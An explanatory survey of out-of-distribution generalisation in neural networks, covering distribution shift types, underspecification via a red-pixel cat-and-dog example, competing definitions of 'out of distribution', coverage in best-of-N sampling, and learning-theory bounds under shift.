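# Out-of-distribution coverage and the robustness of learned representations in neural networks

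## Training distributions, learned representations and new inputs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers collect examples of a task, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs on those examples are right or nearly right. The network then receives inputs its developers never collected, some of which are unlike the examples. For instance, a vision system trained on daytime pictures may have to work at night, or a program trained on one hospital's scans may receive scans from another hospital's machine. Researchers call success on such inputs out-of-distribution generalisation. The question of coverage is how much of this success developers can achieve by widening the training data, and what exactly they would have to add.

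### Fitting a network to examples

In supervised learning, the simplest setting, each training example pairs an input with its correct output. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, gives the example of training a system on a collection of images labeled "cat" or "non-cat" so that it also labels images from outside the collection correctly. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a similar classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, but the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph.

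The network receives a photograph as a list of numbers, x. At 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the list has 150,528 entries. The correct label is y. The network passes x through a chain of layers, which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) defines as s₀ = x, s₁ = f₁(s₀, w₁), s₂ = f₂(s₁, w₂), and so on, where each layer is a function of the previous layer's output and its own parameters w. In this example, the last layer outputs a probability for "cat" and a probability for "dog".

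Training also needs a measure of error, the loss ℓ, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The procedure computes the average loss over the n training examples,

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ),

and lowers it by gradient descent. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The procedure moves every parameter a small step the other way and repeats, usually with a small batch of examples at a time. Nothing in the formula refers to cats. It refers to the labels on n particular photographs, and any setting of the parameters that reproduces those labels counts as a success.

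Developers care about the expected loss over all the inputs the network will receive. They cannot compute it, so they estimate it with the average loss over their training sample. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the training distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different inputs and their correct outputs appear in the training data.

### Representations and linear probes

Each intermediate output sₖ is a representation of the photograph, a list of numbers that earlier layers compute from it and later layers use to compute the answer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that no layer can add information about the picture. Since s₂ is computed from s₁ alone, any information s₂ contains about the label was already in s₁. The layers change how easy the information is to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate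 this with a photograph of a lion printed twice, once as raw computer code and once as a picture. The code contains all the information in the picture, but nobody could recognize the lion from it quickly.

The last layer of a classifier is usually linear. For each class, it multiplies each number in the final representation by a weight and adds up the results, then compares the totals. Training therefore pushes the earlier layers towards a representation in which cats and dogs fall on opposite sides of a flat boundary.

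A feature is a property of the input that a representation encodes or a learned rule uses, such as the shape of an ear or the colour of a pixel. To test whether a layer encodes a feature, researchers fit a linear probe. They freeze the network, run labelled inputs through it and record the layer's representation h. They then train only the weights W and biases b of a separate linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict the feature from h (softmax turns the classifier's scores into probabilities). They score the probe on inputs that it did not train on. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places at once. Fitting a probe is a convex problem, so every local minimum is also a global minimum, and a poor score is unlikely to result from a failure in the fitting.

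A high probe score shows that a property can be decoded from a layer, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a layer can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. The philosopher David Chalmers makes the same distinction between information and use in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The network's output layer may also make poor use of a good representation. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) explains that a probe measures the quality of a representation separately from whether the output layer uses it well.

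Distinguishing the representation from the output layer matters for new inputs because a fault in either can produce the same wrong answers. If a classifier does badly on photographs taken at night, its representation may no longer separate cats from dogs, or it may still separate them while the output layer draws its boundary in the wrong place. A new probe trained on labelled night photographs will fail if the representation has lost the distinction and succeed if only the output layer is at fault.

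Probe results also depend on the data. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim about what a network represents linearly has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, layer, feature definition and dataset. In the red pixel example, nobody could fit a probe for the pixel's colour on the classifier's training photographs, because the colour never varies in them. A probe for "cat" fitted on those photographs might also detect something that no longer correlates with cats when the colour changes.

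### What a held-back test measures

Before releasing a network, developers usually set aside a random part of their data, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the held-out part. This test detects memorisation, because a network that had only stored its training photographs would do badly on the held-out ones. The test gives very little information about how accurate the network will be on photographs from a different source.

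The reason is the same as in opinion polling. *Statistical Learning*, a chapter of Princeton University lecture notes, describes a hypothetical study of 200 residents chosen at random from the town's 31,000. The researchers use data from 160 of them to fit a formula that predicts weight from height, exercise and calories, then test it on the other 40. The typical error is 10 pounds. Because the 40 are a random sample of the town, their average error is a fair estimate of the town's average error. It does not estimate the error for people in Timbuktu. It is also a poor guide to the error for Princeton residents over seven feet tall, who are so few that large errors on them hardly change the average. If everyone in Princeton started eating more and exercising less to gain weight, the formula might fail even for the people whose data were used to fit it.

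The test assumes that training and test examples are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.), meaning that they are separate draws from one distribution. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, note that the case for minimising average training loss rests on this assumption. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a held-back test as a contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution. For the cat and dog classifier, the held-back photographs come from the same pile as the training photographs, so their top-left pixels are also red. Testing on a hundred thousand more photographs from that pile would not show how the classifier responds to a yellow pixel there.

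### Covariate, label and concept shift

A distribution shift occurs when p(x, y), the probability of seeing input x with correct output y, differs between training and use. Three named special cases differ in which part of the distribution stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of correct answers for a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. (In statistics, a covariate is an input variable.) *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not.

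In label shift, the distribution of labels, p(y), changes while the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x | y), stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses the example of medical diagnosis, where diseases become more or less common over the years but keep causing the same symptoms. The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* notes use a population of animals that goes from 50% dogs to 90% dogs. Such a shift changes the best prediction for an unclear picture. If the other animals are all cats, and cats and dogs are equally likely to produce a certain blurry picture, the probability that the picture shows a dog rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

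In concept shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same, but the distribution of correct answers for a given input, p(y | x), changes. For example, Americans use different names for soft drinks in different parts of the country, so the right word for the same drink depends on where the question is asked.

Real shifts are often mixtures, and usage varies. Liu and colleagues, for instance, sort shifts into covariate and concept shift only. The categories matter because any expectation that a network will cope with new inputs includes an assumption about what stays fixed. The textbook chapter gives an example in which the pictures stay the same but every label flips, so that all "cats" are now "dogs". Without new labels, no algorithm could distinguish this case from one in which nothing had changed.

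### The red pixel

Now suppose the top-left pixel turns yellow. The variable a represents the animal (0 for a cat, 1 for a dog), and c represents the colour of the pixel (0 for red, 1 for yellow). The intended rule outputs a. Aaronson and colleagues compare it with the rule a ⊕ c, where ⊕ (exclusive or) gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

In every training photograph c = 0, and a ⊕ 0 = a, so the two rules give the same answer for each photograph. They therefore have the same training loss and the same accuracy on the held-back photographs. In the yellow-pixel photographs c = 1, and a ⊕ 1 = 1 − a, so the flipping rule calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat, while the intended rule still labels them all correctly.

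Other rules are also possible. A rule that depends on both the animal and the colour must give an output for four combinations, and the training data determine the output for only two of them.

| Rule | Red, cat | Red, dog | Yellow, cat | Yellow, dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended (a) | cat | dog | cat | dog |
| Flip on yellow (a ⊕ c) | cat | dog | dog | cat |
| Yellow means cat | cat | dog | cat | cat |
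| Yellow means dog | cat | dog | dog | dog |

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different rules that perform equally well on held-out data. The rule it returns then depends on something other than measured accuracy, such as the network's design or even the random initial values of its parameters.

For example, suppose the final representation consisted of two numbers, a and c, and the output layer computed a score ua + vc + b, answering "dog" when the score is positive. Since c is 0 in every training photograph, the gradient for the weight v is always 0, and plain gradient descent leaves v at its initial value. If that value is near zero, the classifier follows the intended rule. If it is large, the classifier labels every yellow animal "dog" when v is positive and "cat" when v is negative. The output layer can't learn the flipping rule,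 because no weighted sum of a and c reproduces a ⊕ c, so an earlier layer would have had to compute that combination. The features in the representation therefore limit which mistakes the output layer can make, but don't rule out all of them.

Aaronson and colleagues argue that classical learning theory, which assumes one distribution for training and test, cannot explain why a practical system would succeed on a yellow pixel, though they say nobody seriously expects it to fail. Whether the flipping rule is more complicated than the intended one depends on the network's basic features. If b = a ⊕ c were a basic feature, the intended rule would be the more complicated one, b ⊕ c. This is a new form of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" riddle about induction. The red pixel is also a purer case of the problem than a shortcut (a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not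 in use), because its colour predicts nothing in training.

People would class a change from a red to a yellow corner pixel as covariate shift because a cat is still a cat, but they know this from outside the training data, which contain no photographs with yellow corners. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition of concept shift breaks down where inputs in use fall outside the support of the training distribution, meaning the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability. For those inputs, p(y | x) can take any value without contradicting the training distribution. The developers therefore have to get their own knowledge that yellow-cornered cats are cats into the network. Reweighting, a standard remedy for covariate shift, can't do this because it gives more weight to training examples that are more common in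 use than in training, and there are no yellow-cornered examples to reweight.

### Three forms of the coverage question

Suppose training had to include every kind of input the system will meet. In this example, that would mean adding both cats and dogs with yellow corners. All four columns of the table would then have training examples, and only the intended rule would fit them all. Training can't include every possible input, however. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* notes that even enormous image collections contain only a tiny fraction of the possible megapixel images. At 24 bits per pixel, the number of such images has more than seven million digits. The requirement therefore has to apply to kinds of input, and somebody must decide which differences make a new kind.

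Perhaps the training data only needs to include every attribute value, not every combination. If yellow corners appeared only on cats, for example, the data would rule out the flipping rule and "yellow means dog", since both mislabel yellow-cornered cats. "Yellow means cat" would still fit all the training data, so the label given to yellow-cornered dogs would depend on whether the network handles the animal and the colour separately. If it did, training data for ten attributes with two values each would need to cover only 20 values instead of 1,024 combinations.

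The least demanding possibility is that training needs only enough variety to force the right representation. Even if yellow corners never appeared in training, varied backgrounds, lighting and borders might push the network to rely on features of the animal rather than a single pixel. Seth Herd, in the essay *Broadening the training set for alignment*, similarly hopes that training future AI systems on a value or principle from more "angles" would help them develop richer representations of it. Herd also finds the division into held-back and out-of-distribution tests too coarse, and uses forks as an example. For a network trained on forks with three and five tines, a fork with four lies between familiar cases, and one with six lies beyond them in a single respect. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table, is far from the training data in several respects at once. Herd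 compares this last case to training a model as a chatbot and hoping that the result carries over to running the world.

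## What counts as out of distribution, and what coverage means

The usual formal definition, given in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), treats test data as out of distribution whenever its distribution differs from that of the training data. Even a harmless difference counts, such as a slightly higher proportion of tabby cats in the test set. The definition also applies only to whole distributions, while people often want to know whether a single input is out of distribution.

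Researchers use "out of distribution" to mean different things. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found three meanings in work on detecting unfamiliar inputs: the input has a correct label that the classifier cannot give, it comes from changed conditions such as rain, or somebody has deliberately altered it to cause an error. Most of that work uses the first meaning, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that the ambiguity may lead people to believe they have made progress on unfamiliar data in general when that progress holds only in limited cases.

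There are at least five definitions of "out of distribution" for a single input. The table applies them to three inputs. Two are a fork with four tines and a fork with six, shown to a network trained on equal numbers of three-tined and five-tined forks. The other is a cat photograph from the red-pixel classifier's training set, with its top-left pixel changed to yellow.

| "Out of distribution" means | Four tines | Six tines | Yellow pixel |
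|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the support | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In a region of low density | Depends on the density estimate | Usually | Depends on the density estimate |
| Outside the convex hull | No by tine count, almost certainly by pixels | Yes | Yes |
| Far away in representation space | Depends on the network | Depends on the network | Depends on the network |
| Needing a different rule from the learned one | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |

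### Support and density

All three inputs fall outside the support if the training distribution gives them zero probability. But developers have only a sample, and they can't tell from it where the support ends. If camera noise can turn any pixel any colour, even with a tiny probability, every possible image is inside the support.

Guérin and colleagues illustrate the lack of a clear boundary around the distribution with a network that classifies CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy is 93.7% on the original test images. Doubling, tripling and quadrupling their brightness lowers it to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. This decline doesn't show at what brightness the photographs leave the distribution. The researchers conclude that only the training examples are unambiguously inside it.

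Using density replaces the yes-or-no question with a threshold, and an input is out of distribution when p(x) falls below it. This requires an estimate of p, and different estimates can classify the same input differently. Suppose a developer fits a bell curve to the tine counts in the fork data. With a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the estimated density is 0.40 at four tines, 0.24 at three and five, and 0.05 at six. The four-tined fork gets the highest density even though it never appeared in training. An estimate with a narrow peak at each observed count would give it a density near zero.

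Even a perfect estimate of the training density can fail to identify out-of-distribution data. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik (2022) consider training data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and new data from one with mean 0 and a much smaller standard deviation ε. The new points are concentrated near the peak of the training density, so their average log density under the training distribution is higher than that of fresh samples from it, by (1 − ε²)/2.

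In high dimensions, a region of high density can contain almost no samples. Samples from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions lie in a thin shell about √d from the centre. With 1,000 dimensions, the density at the centre is about e⁵⁰⁰ times the density in the shell, but samples practically never fall near the centre. Zhang and Wischik use these facts to explain why a density model trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images. They consider low density a reasonable test for outliers, but argue that deciding whether an input came from another distribution requires specifying that distribution and comparing the two densities.

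### The convex hull

The convex hull of the training points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Under a common definition, prediction inside the hull is interpolation and prediction outside it is extrapolation.

If forks are represented only by tine count, a four-tined fork lies inside the hull, since 4 = ½ × 3 + ½ × 5, and a six-tined fork lies outside. If the points are pictures instead, the four-tined fork is outside as well, because averaging a picture of a three-tined fork with one of a five-tined fork produces a double exposure, not a picture of a four-tined fork. The photograph with the yellow corner pixel is also outside the hull. In standard colour coding, pure red and pure yellow differ only in their green value, which is zero for the corner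 pixel of every training photograph and therefore zero in every weighted average. Changing that one number, out of the photograph's 150,528, is enough to put it outside the hull.

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, almost every new point lies outside the convex hull of the training points, including ordinary test examples from the training distribution. A short calculation for points in a ball shows why. Let the N training points lie in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 around the origin. For each training point xᵢ, draw the smaller ball whose diameter is the line from the origin to xᵢ. A point p lies outside this small ball exactly when p·xᵢ < p·p. Now suppose p is in the hull but outside every small ball. Since p is a weighted average of the xᵢ, averaging the inequalities with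 the same weights gives p·p < p·p, which is impossible. The small balls therefore cover the whole hull. Each has at most half the radius of the big ball, and so at most 1/2ᵈ of its volume, which means the hull fills at most N/2ᵈ of the big ball.

With a million training points spread evenly through a ball, a new point drawn the same way has less than one chance in a thousand of falling inside their convex hull in 30 dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the chance is below one in 10²⁴.

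Balestriero and colleagues restate a theorem of Bárány and Füredi as saying that, as the dimension d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of N samples tends to 0 if N is below 2^(d/2)/d and to 1 if N is above it. At 100 dimensions this threshold is about 10¹³ points. The claim about smaller samples is right, but the claim about larger ones is far too optimistic for a single new point, and correcting it strengthens the case against interpolation. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) reports a result of Pivovarov's that it takes roughly d^(d/2) points for the hull to fill most of a ball, which is 10¹⁰⁰ points at 100 dimensions. For a cube it takes about 2.14ᵈ, or 10³³.

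Balestriero and colleagues argue that the relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space containing the data, although photographs may lie on a thin, curved surface within pixel space. In their simulations, even when the data lay along a single curve, the number of samples needed grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve wound through.

They also tested random subsets of the 512 numbers that a network produced for each picture after training on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. With 10 numbers, 90% of the ImageNet test photographs fell inside the hull of the training photographs, compared with 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found every CIFAR-10 test image outside the hull, both in pixels and in a trained network's 64-number representation. In pixel space,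 the farthest test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, while the average distance between two training images was 4,838. Yousefzadeh calls this moderate extrapolation and distinguishes it from extrapolating beyond the scope of the training set, such as using a shoe classifier to find tumours in liver scans.

Networks classify most of these test images correctly, so being outside the hull is a poor predictor of failure. But the argument is no reason to expect success on new kinds of input. A test photograph outside the hull still comes from the training distribution, unlike the two-tined wooden fork seen from below. Balestriero and colleagues call for geometric definitions that better match how well models generalise.

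### Distance in a learned representation

The most developed reply to the hull argument is that an input should be judged by how close it lies to training examples in the space where the model makes its prediction. Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, tested this on models that predict energies and forces in groups of atoms. They described each atom's surroundings by a list of numbers. All the test points lay inside the hull when they used only the two most informative combinations of these numbers, but almost none did with the 10 to 20 combinations the models needed to reach their best accuracy.

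They then estimated how densely the training data filled the region around each test point, as ρ = (k − 1)/(MV), where M is the number of training points and V is the volume that holds the k nearest training points. Errors rose steadily as this density fell. The exact relationship varied with the material, the model and the representation, which was designed by hand in this study.

In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to learned representations. They set up more than 700 tests in which the training data lacked some group of materials, such as everything containing magnesium. The researchers call all of these tests "statistically" out of distribution, meaning out of distribution by the usual standard. They call a material "representationally" out of distribution only if few training materials lie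 near it in the model's representation.

Materials of a kind excluded from training often still fell inside the region the training data covered. When Li and colleagues removed magnesium from training, 76% of the magnesium compounds were still in well-covered regions. When they removed oxygen, 87% of the oxygen compounds fell outside, and on those the model's predictions explained almost none of the variation in energy. An earlier study had trained models on simpler materials and presented their success on materials with five or more elements as an emergent ability of large models. Li and colleagues found that 92% of those materials were inside the covered region. The effect of more training data also depended on coverage. It reduced errors inside the covered region, but for hydrogen compounds, which were mostly outside it, a hundredfold increase in training data without hydrogen raised the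 error about fivefold.

This is good evidence that a removed category is often less new than its name suggests. However, Li and colleagues measured density on a two-dimensional map of the representation, and such maps distort geometry. They also acknowledge that density tracks error only on average.

More fundamentally, the representation comes from the same training whose limits it is supposed to reveal. Suppose the red-pixel classifier represents only a ⊕ c, the animal flipped when the pixel is yellow. A yellow-cornered cat then has exactly the same representation as a red-cornered dog, so its distance from the training data is zero even though the classifier's answer is wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), a position paper, makes the same objection to detectors that rely on a classifier's features. It gives the example of a cat and dog classifier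 that may confidently misclassify an aeroplane because it never had to learn what distinguishes aeroplanes from pets.

How close the four-tined fork is to the familiar forks also depends on what the network has learned. It will lie between the familiar clusters if the network encodes the number of tines as a quantity, but it may lie far from both if the network has learned a separate detector for each familiar shape.

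### Inputs that need a different rule

One can also define the boundary by the model's mistakes. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f is the model and Ω gives the true answer. For example, the rules "several tines and a handle" and "between three and five tines" both fit the training data for forks, but a six-tined fork is within a network's scope only if the network has learned the first rule. For language models, a related notion, functional novelty, depends on whether a task needs a new sequence of operations, regardless of how familiar its words are.

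Defining "out of distribution" by scope, so that it means any input the model gets wrong, is precise and matches what users care about. But this definition includes ordinary inputs that the model happens to get wrong, and applying it requires knowing the right answers. It also can't explain why a model failed, since calling the input out of distribution would only repeat that the model got it wrong.

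### Six things that coverage can count

Claims about coverage are ambiguous in a similar way. Under the support definition, a training distribution covers the inputs a model can meet in use if it gives each of them a non-zero probability. A training set drawn from that distribution can still lack examples of rare inputs. If one photograph in a million has a yellow corner, a training set of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one such photograph.

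Density coverage concerns both whether an input can appear in training and how often it does. Suppose photographs with yellow corners make up one in 10,000 training photographs and half of the photographs in use. A network that mislabelled all of them would lose 0.01 percentage points of accuracy in training and 50 points in use. The support is complete, but errors on these photographs add very little to the average training loss.

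Other definitions count attributes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines these as factors of variation in the data, such as colour, shape and size, so they belong to the dataset and not to any model. Coverage can require every single value, every pair of values or every full combination, which for ten two-valued attributes means 20, 180 or 1,024 items. Two examples can cover all 20 values if one has the value 0 for every attribute and the other has the value 1. If the first is a cat and the second a dog, any of the ten attributes predicts the label perfectly, so value coverage alone may be almost no guide to which attribute the network will use.

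Covering every pair of values prevents this, because any two attributes then appear in all four combinations. Six well-chosen examples can cover every pair, but they can't determine a rule that depends on three attributes at once, since three attributes have eight combinations.

Developers often don't know which attributes will change, so they count domains instead, such as hospitals or drawing styles. This saves them from listing the differences, but knowing that a model was trained on five hospitals doesn't tell them how a sixth will differ. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that domains can vary in many attributes at once. A new domain will therefore probably lie outside the convex hull of the training domains.

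For a system that acts, one can count situations. A situation includes what the system perceives, what it can do, and what would happen as a result. The same camera image of an empty road belongs to different situations at 20 and at 120 kilometres per hour. Proposals to broaden alignment training aim to cover more situations, particularly high-stakes ones.

### Coverage of good responses

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses "coverage" in a different sense, to mean whether a language model gives enough probability to good responses after pre-training. Pre-training is the stage in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection.

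Coverage matters for best-of-N sampling, in which the model produces N responses to a prompt and a scoring procedure keeps the best. Even a good scorer can't pick a correct response unless the model produces one. If each attempt is correct with probability q, the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. For a hundred attempts, that chance is 63% when q = 1% and 1% when q = 0.01%.

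The coverage profile turns this into a measure for a whole set of prompts:

Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ].

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the data distribution π, and π̂ is the model. The profile Cov_N is the fraction of cases in which the response is at least N times less likely under the model than under the data distribution, so a high value means bad coverage. If each question has exactly one correct response and the data always contain it, then π(y | x) = 1. In that case, Cov_N is the share of questions on which the model gives the correct response a probability of 1/N or less, and so probably won't produce it in N attempts.

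Two hypothetical models show how this differs from the ordinary training loss, the average of −log π̂(y | x). Model A gives the correct response a probability of 2% on every question. Model B gives it 90% on four-fifths of the questions and one in a million on the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 3.91 | 2.85 |
| Cov₁₀ | 100% | 20% |
| Success with 10 attempts | 18% | 80% |
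| Cov₁₀₀ | 0% | 20% |
| Success with 100 attempts | 87% | 80% |

Model B has the lower loss and does much better with ten attempts, but Model A does better with a hundred because none of its correct responses is too improbable to be sampled. The loss is an average, so it cannot show this, while the coverage profile records how many responses fall below each threshold. Chen and colleagues prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the model's average divergence from the data kept improving during training while its coverage sometimes got worse.

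They also prove that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than the loss. For example, a response with a probability of 0.1% will be missing from a sample of 500 about 61% of the time. A model that copies the observed frequencies will then give it a probability of zero, which makes the expected loss on new data infinite, even though only 0.1% of responses lack coverage.

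For these results, Chen and colleagues assume that the data distribution already contains good responses to the task with at least some minimum probability. If it produces a correct response 10% of the time, a coverage failure of 1% can cause an error of up to 10%, since all the missing responses may be correct ones. They also assume that the prompts in training and in use come from the same distribution. Their analysis explains how a model can inherit coverage from its data, but not what happens on kinds of prompts that the data lack.

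### The boundary of a language model's training data

It is hard to check whether a language model's training data contain a given kind of prompt. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that training on text from the whole web has blurred the line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by using a small model trained from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain practically no typing errors. Stories with typing errors are then outside the training distribution in a way the researchers control. They could not do this with a large commercial model, because its training data already include typing errors.

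When training data are public, researchers can search them. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, estimates how much its unusual pictures overlap with open training datasets. It concludes with 95% confidence that the overlap is at most 5% for at least 90% of open-source models. But most developers don't publish their data, and the measured overlap depends on how similar two items must be to count as a match.

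Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, use the model itself as a measuring instrument. They calculate the perplexity of a statement with tokens u₁, …, u_N (words or parts of words),

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) ),

which is high when the model finds the text hard to predict. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. To check the method, they used OLMo, a family of models with public training data, and found that perplexity was highly correlated with how often a statement's word sequences occur in those data.

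Perplexity is a density measure and has the same weaknesses as other density measures. A page that repeats a single word has low perplexity because it is easy to predict after the first few lines, though very few real pages look like that. Perplexity also mixes what the data contained with what the model learned from them, so a model that generalises well will have low perplexity on some entirely new text. It is sensitive to wording too. Haller and colleagues raise it by reordering the words in sentences to imitate the film character Yoda, which leaves the content as familiar as before.

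A shift is harder to detect when the input still looks familiar. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that for language models the goals, the form of the interaction or the scoring rule can shift, as well as the inputs. An instruction to delete old backup files may have low perplexity whether the model can only give advice or can delete the files itself.

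## How much overlap between training and use the theory requires

Developers who know exactly what their training data contain still need to know how much of each kind of input is enough. Learning theory has answers for idealised learners. The oldest answer assumes that inputs have the same distribution in training and in use, and later results use weaker assumptions.

### From one distribution to two

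Suppose a learner has a list of N possible rules. One of them, f, is always right, and the learner picks any rule that agrees with f on all m training examples. Call a rule bad if its error rate is at least ε. A bad rule gets a random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, so it survives m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any bad rule on the list survives is therefore at most N·e^(−εm). This is no more than δ when

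m ≥ (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)).

For a million rules, an error rate of 1% and a 99% chance of success, about 1,840 examples are enough. Rules with continuously adjustable numbers are infinitely many, so Blumer and three co-authors' classic 1989 bound replaces ln N with the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Under this bound, (d/ε) log(1/(δε)) examples are enough, up to a constant factor.

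Aaronson and colleagues extend the argument to a test distribution D′ that differs from the training distribution D, while the true rule f stays the same. They compare the two distributions by the worst-case ratio

ρ(ε) = inf Pr_D[E] / Pr_D′[E],

where E ranges over all sets of inputs that have a probability of at least ε in use. Suppose this ratio is at least r, and suppose a rule h is wrong on at least a fraction ε of the inputs in use. Let E be the set of inputs on which h and f disagree. Its probability in use is at least ε, so its probability in training is at least rε. In other words, any rule that is bad in use is also bad in training, by the weaker standard of rε. The classic argument then eliminates all such rules once

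m ≥ (1/rε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)).

Suppose night scenes make up 1% of a vision system's training data and 50% of its inputs in use, with the same variety of night scenes in both. The ratio for night scenes is 0.01/0.50 = 0.02, and no set of inputs has a lower ratio. The learner therefore needs 1/0.02 = 50 times as many examples, about 92,000 instead of 1,840. (In the VC version, an extra logarithm makes the increase somewhat larger.) A rule that is wrong only on one night scene in 50 has an error rate of 1% in use but 0.02% in training, so detecting its errors takes about 50 times as many examples.

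If training contains no night scenes, r is 0 and no number of examples meets the condition. This doesn't prove that the system will fail at night, because the bound covers every rule that fits the training data, not only the one the system learns. Without night scenes in training, those rules include some that get every night scene wrong.

Inputs missing from training matter less if they are rare in use. Suppose training includes no night scenes, night scenes make up 0.5% of use, and the developers accept an error rate of 1%. Any set of inputs that makes up 1% of use must then be at least half day scenes, so the lowest ratio of such a set's probability in training to its probability in use is about one half, and the data requirement only doubles. The system could get every night scene wrong and still meet the target.

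These results assume that some available rule is perfect. Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for noisy labels, in which the error in use is at most (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest training error any available rule achieves and λ is the lowest sum of training error and test error for a single rule. With r = 0.02, an opt of 0.1% and a λ of 0.2% add 15 percentage points to the bound, and more data can't reduce that amount. The number of examples also grows with 1/r² in this version, so it would be 2,500 times larger for the night scenes.

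### Measuring the gap by subtraction

An older bound compares the two distributions by subtracting probabilities instead of dividing them. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a rule h trained in a source domain S and used in a target domain T. They prove that

error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ,

leaving out a term for sampling error. The term ½d(S, T), half the "divergence" between the domains, comes from looking at how often two rules in the class disagree with each other. It is the largest difference between that rate in S and in T, over all pairs of rules. As before, λ is the lowest sum of source and target errors for a single rule, which we can call h*.

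The proof compares h with h*, and h* with the true labels. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate in the source by at most ½d. Whenever h and h* disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate in the source is at most error_S(h) + error_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

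Developers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to predict which domain an input came from. In the night example, the best classifier predicts "use" for every night scene and "training" for every day scene. It misclassifies 1% of the training inputs and 50% of the inputs in use, so half the divergence is 1 − 0.01 − 0.50 = 0.49. Estimating λ is harder because it requires labels from both domains.

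The table applies both bounds to different amounts of night data, when half the scenes in use are night scenes. It assumes a million rules, one of which is always right, and a 99% chance of success. The last column also assumes that the learned rule makes no errors in the source domain.

| Night scenes in training | Ratio r | Examples that guarantee 1% error | Highest error under the divergence bound |
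|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,840 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 9,200 | 40% |
| 1% | 0.02 | 92,000 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 920,000 | 49.9% |
| None | 0 | No guarantee | 50% |

As long as the ratio is above zero, enough examples can lower the guaranteed error as far as the developers want. But more examples don't change the divergence, so the subtraction bound stays near 50% even with many night scenes in the training set.

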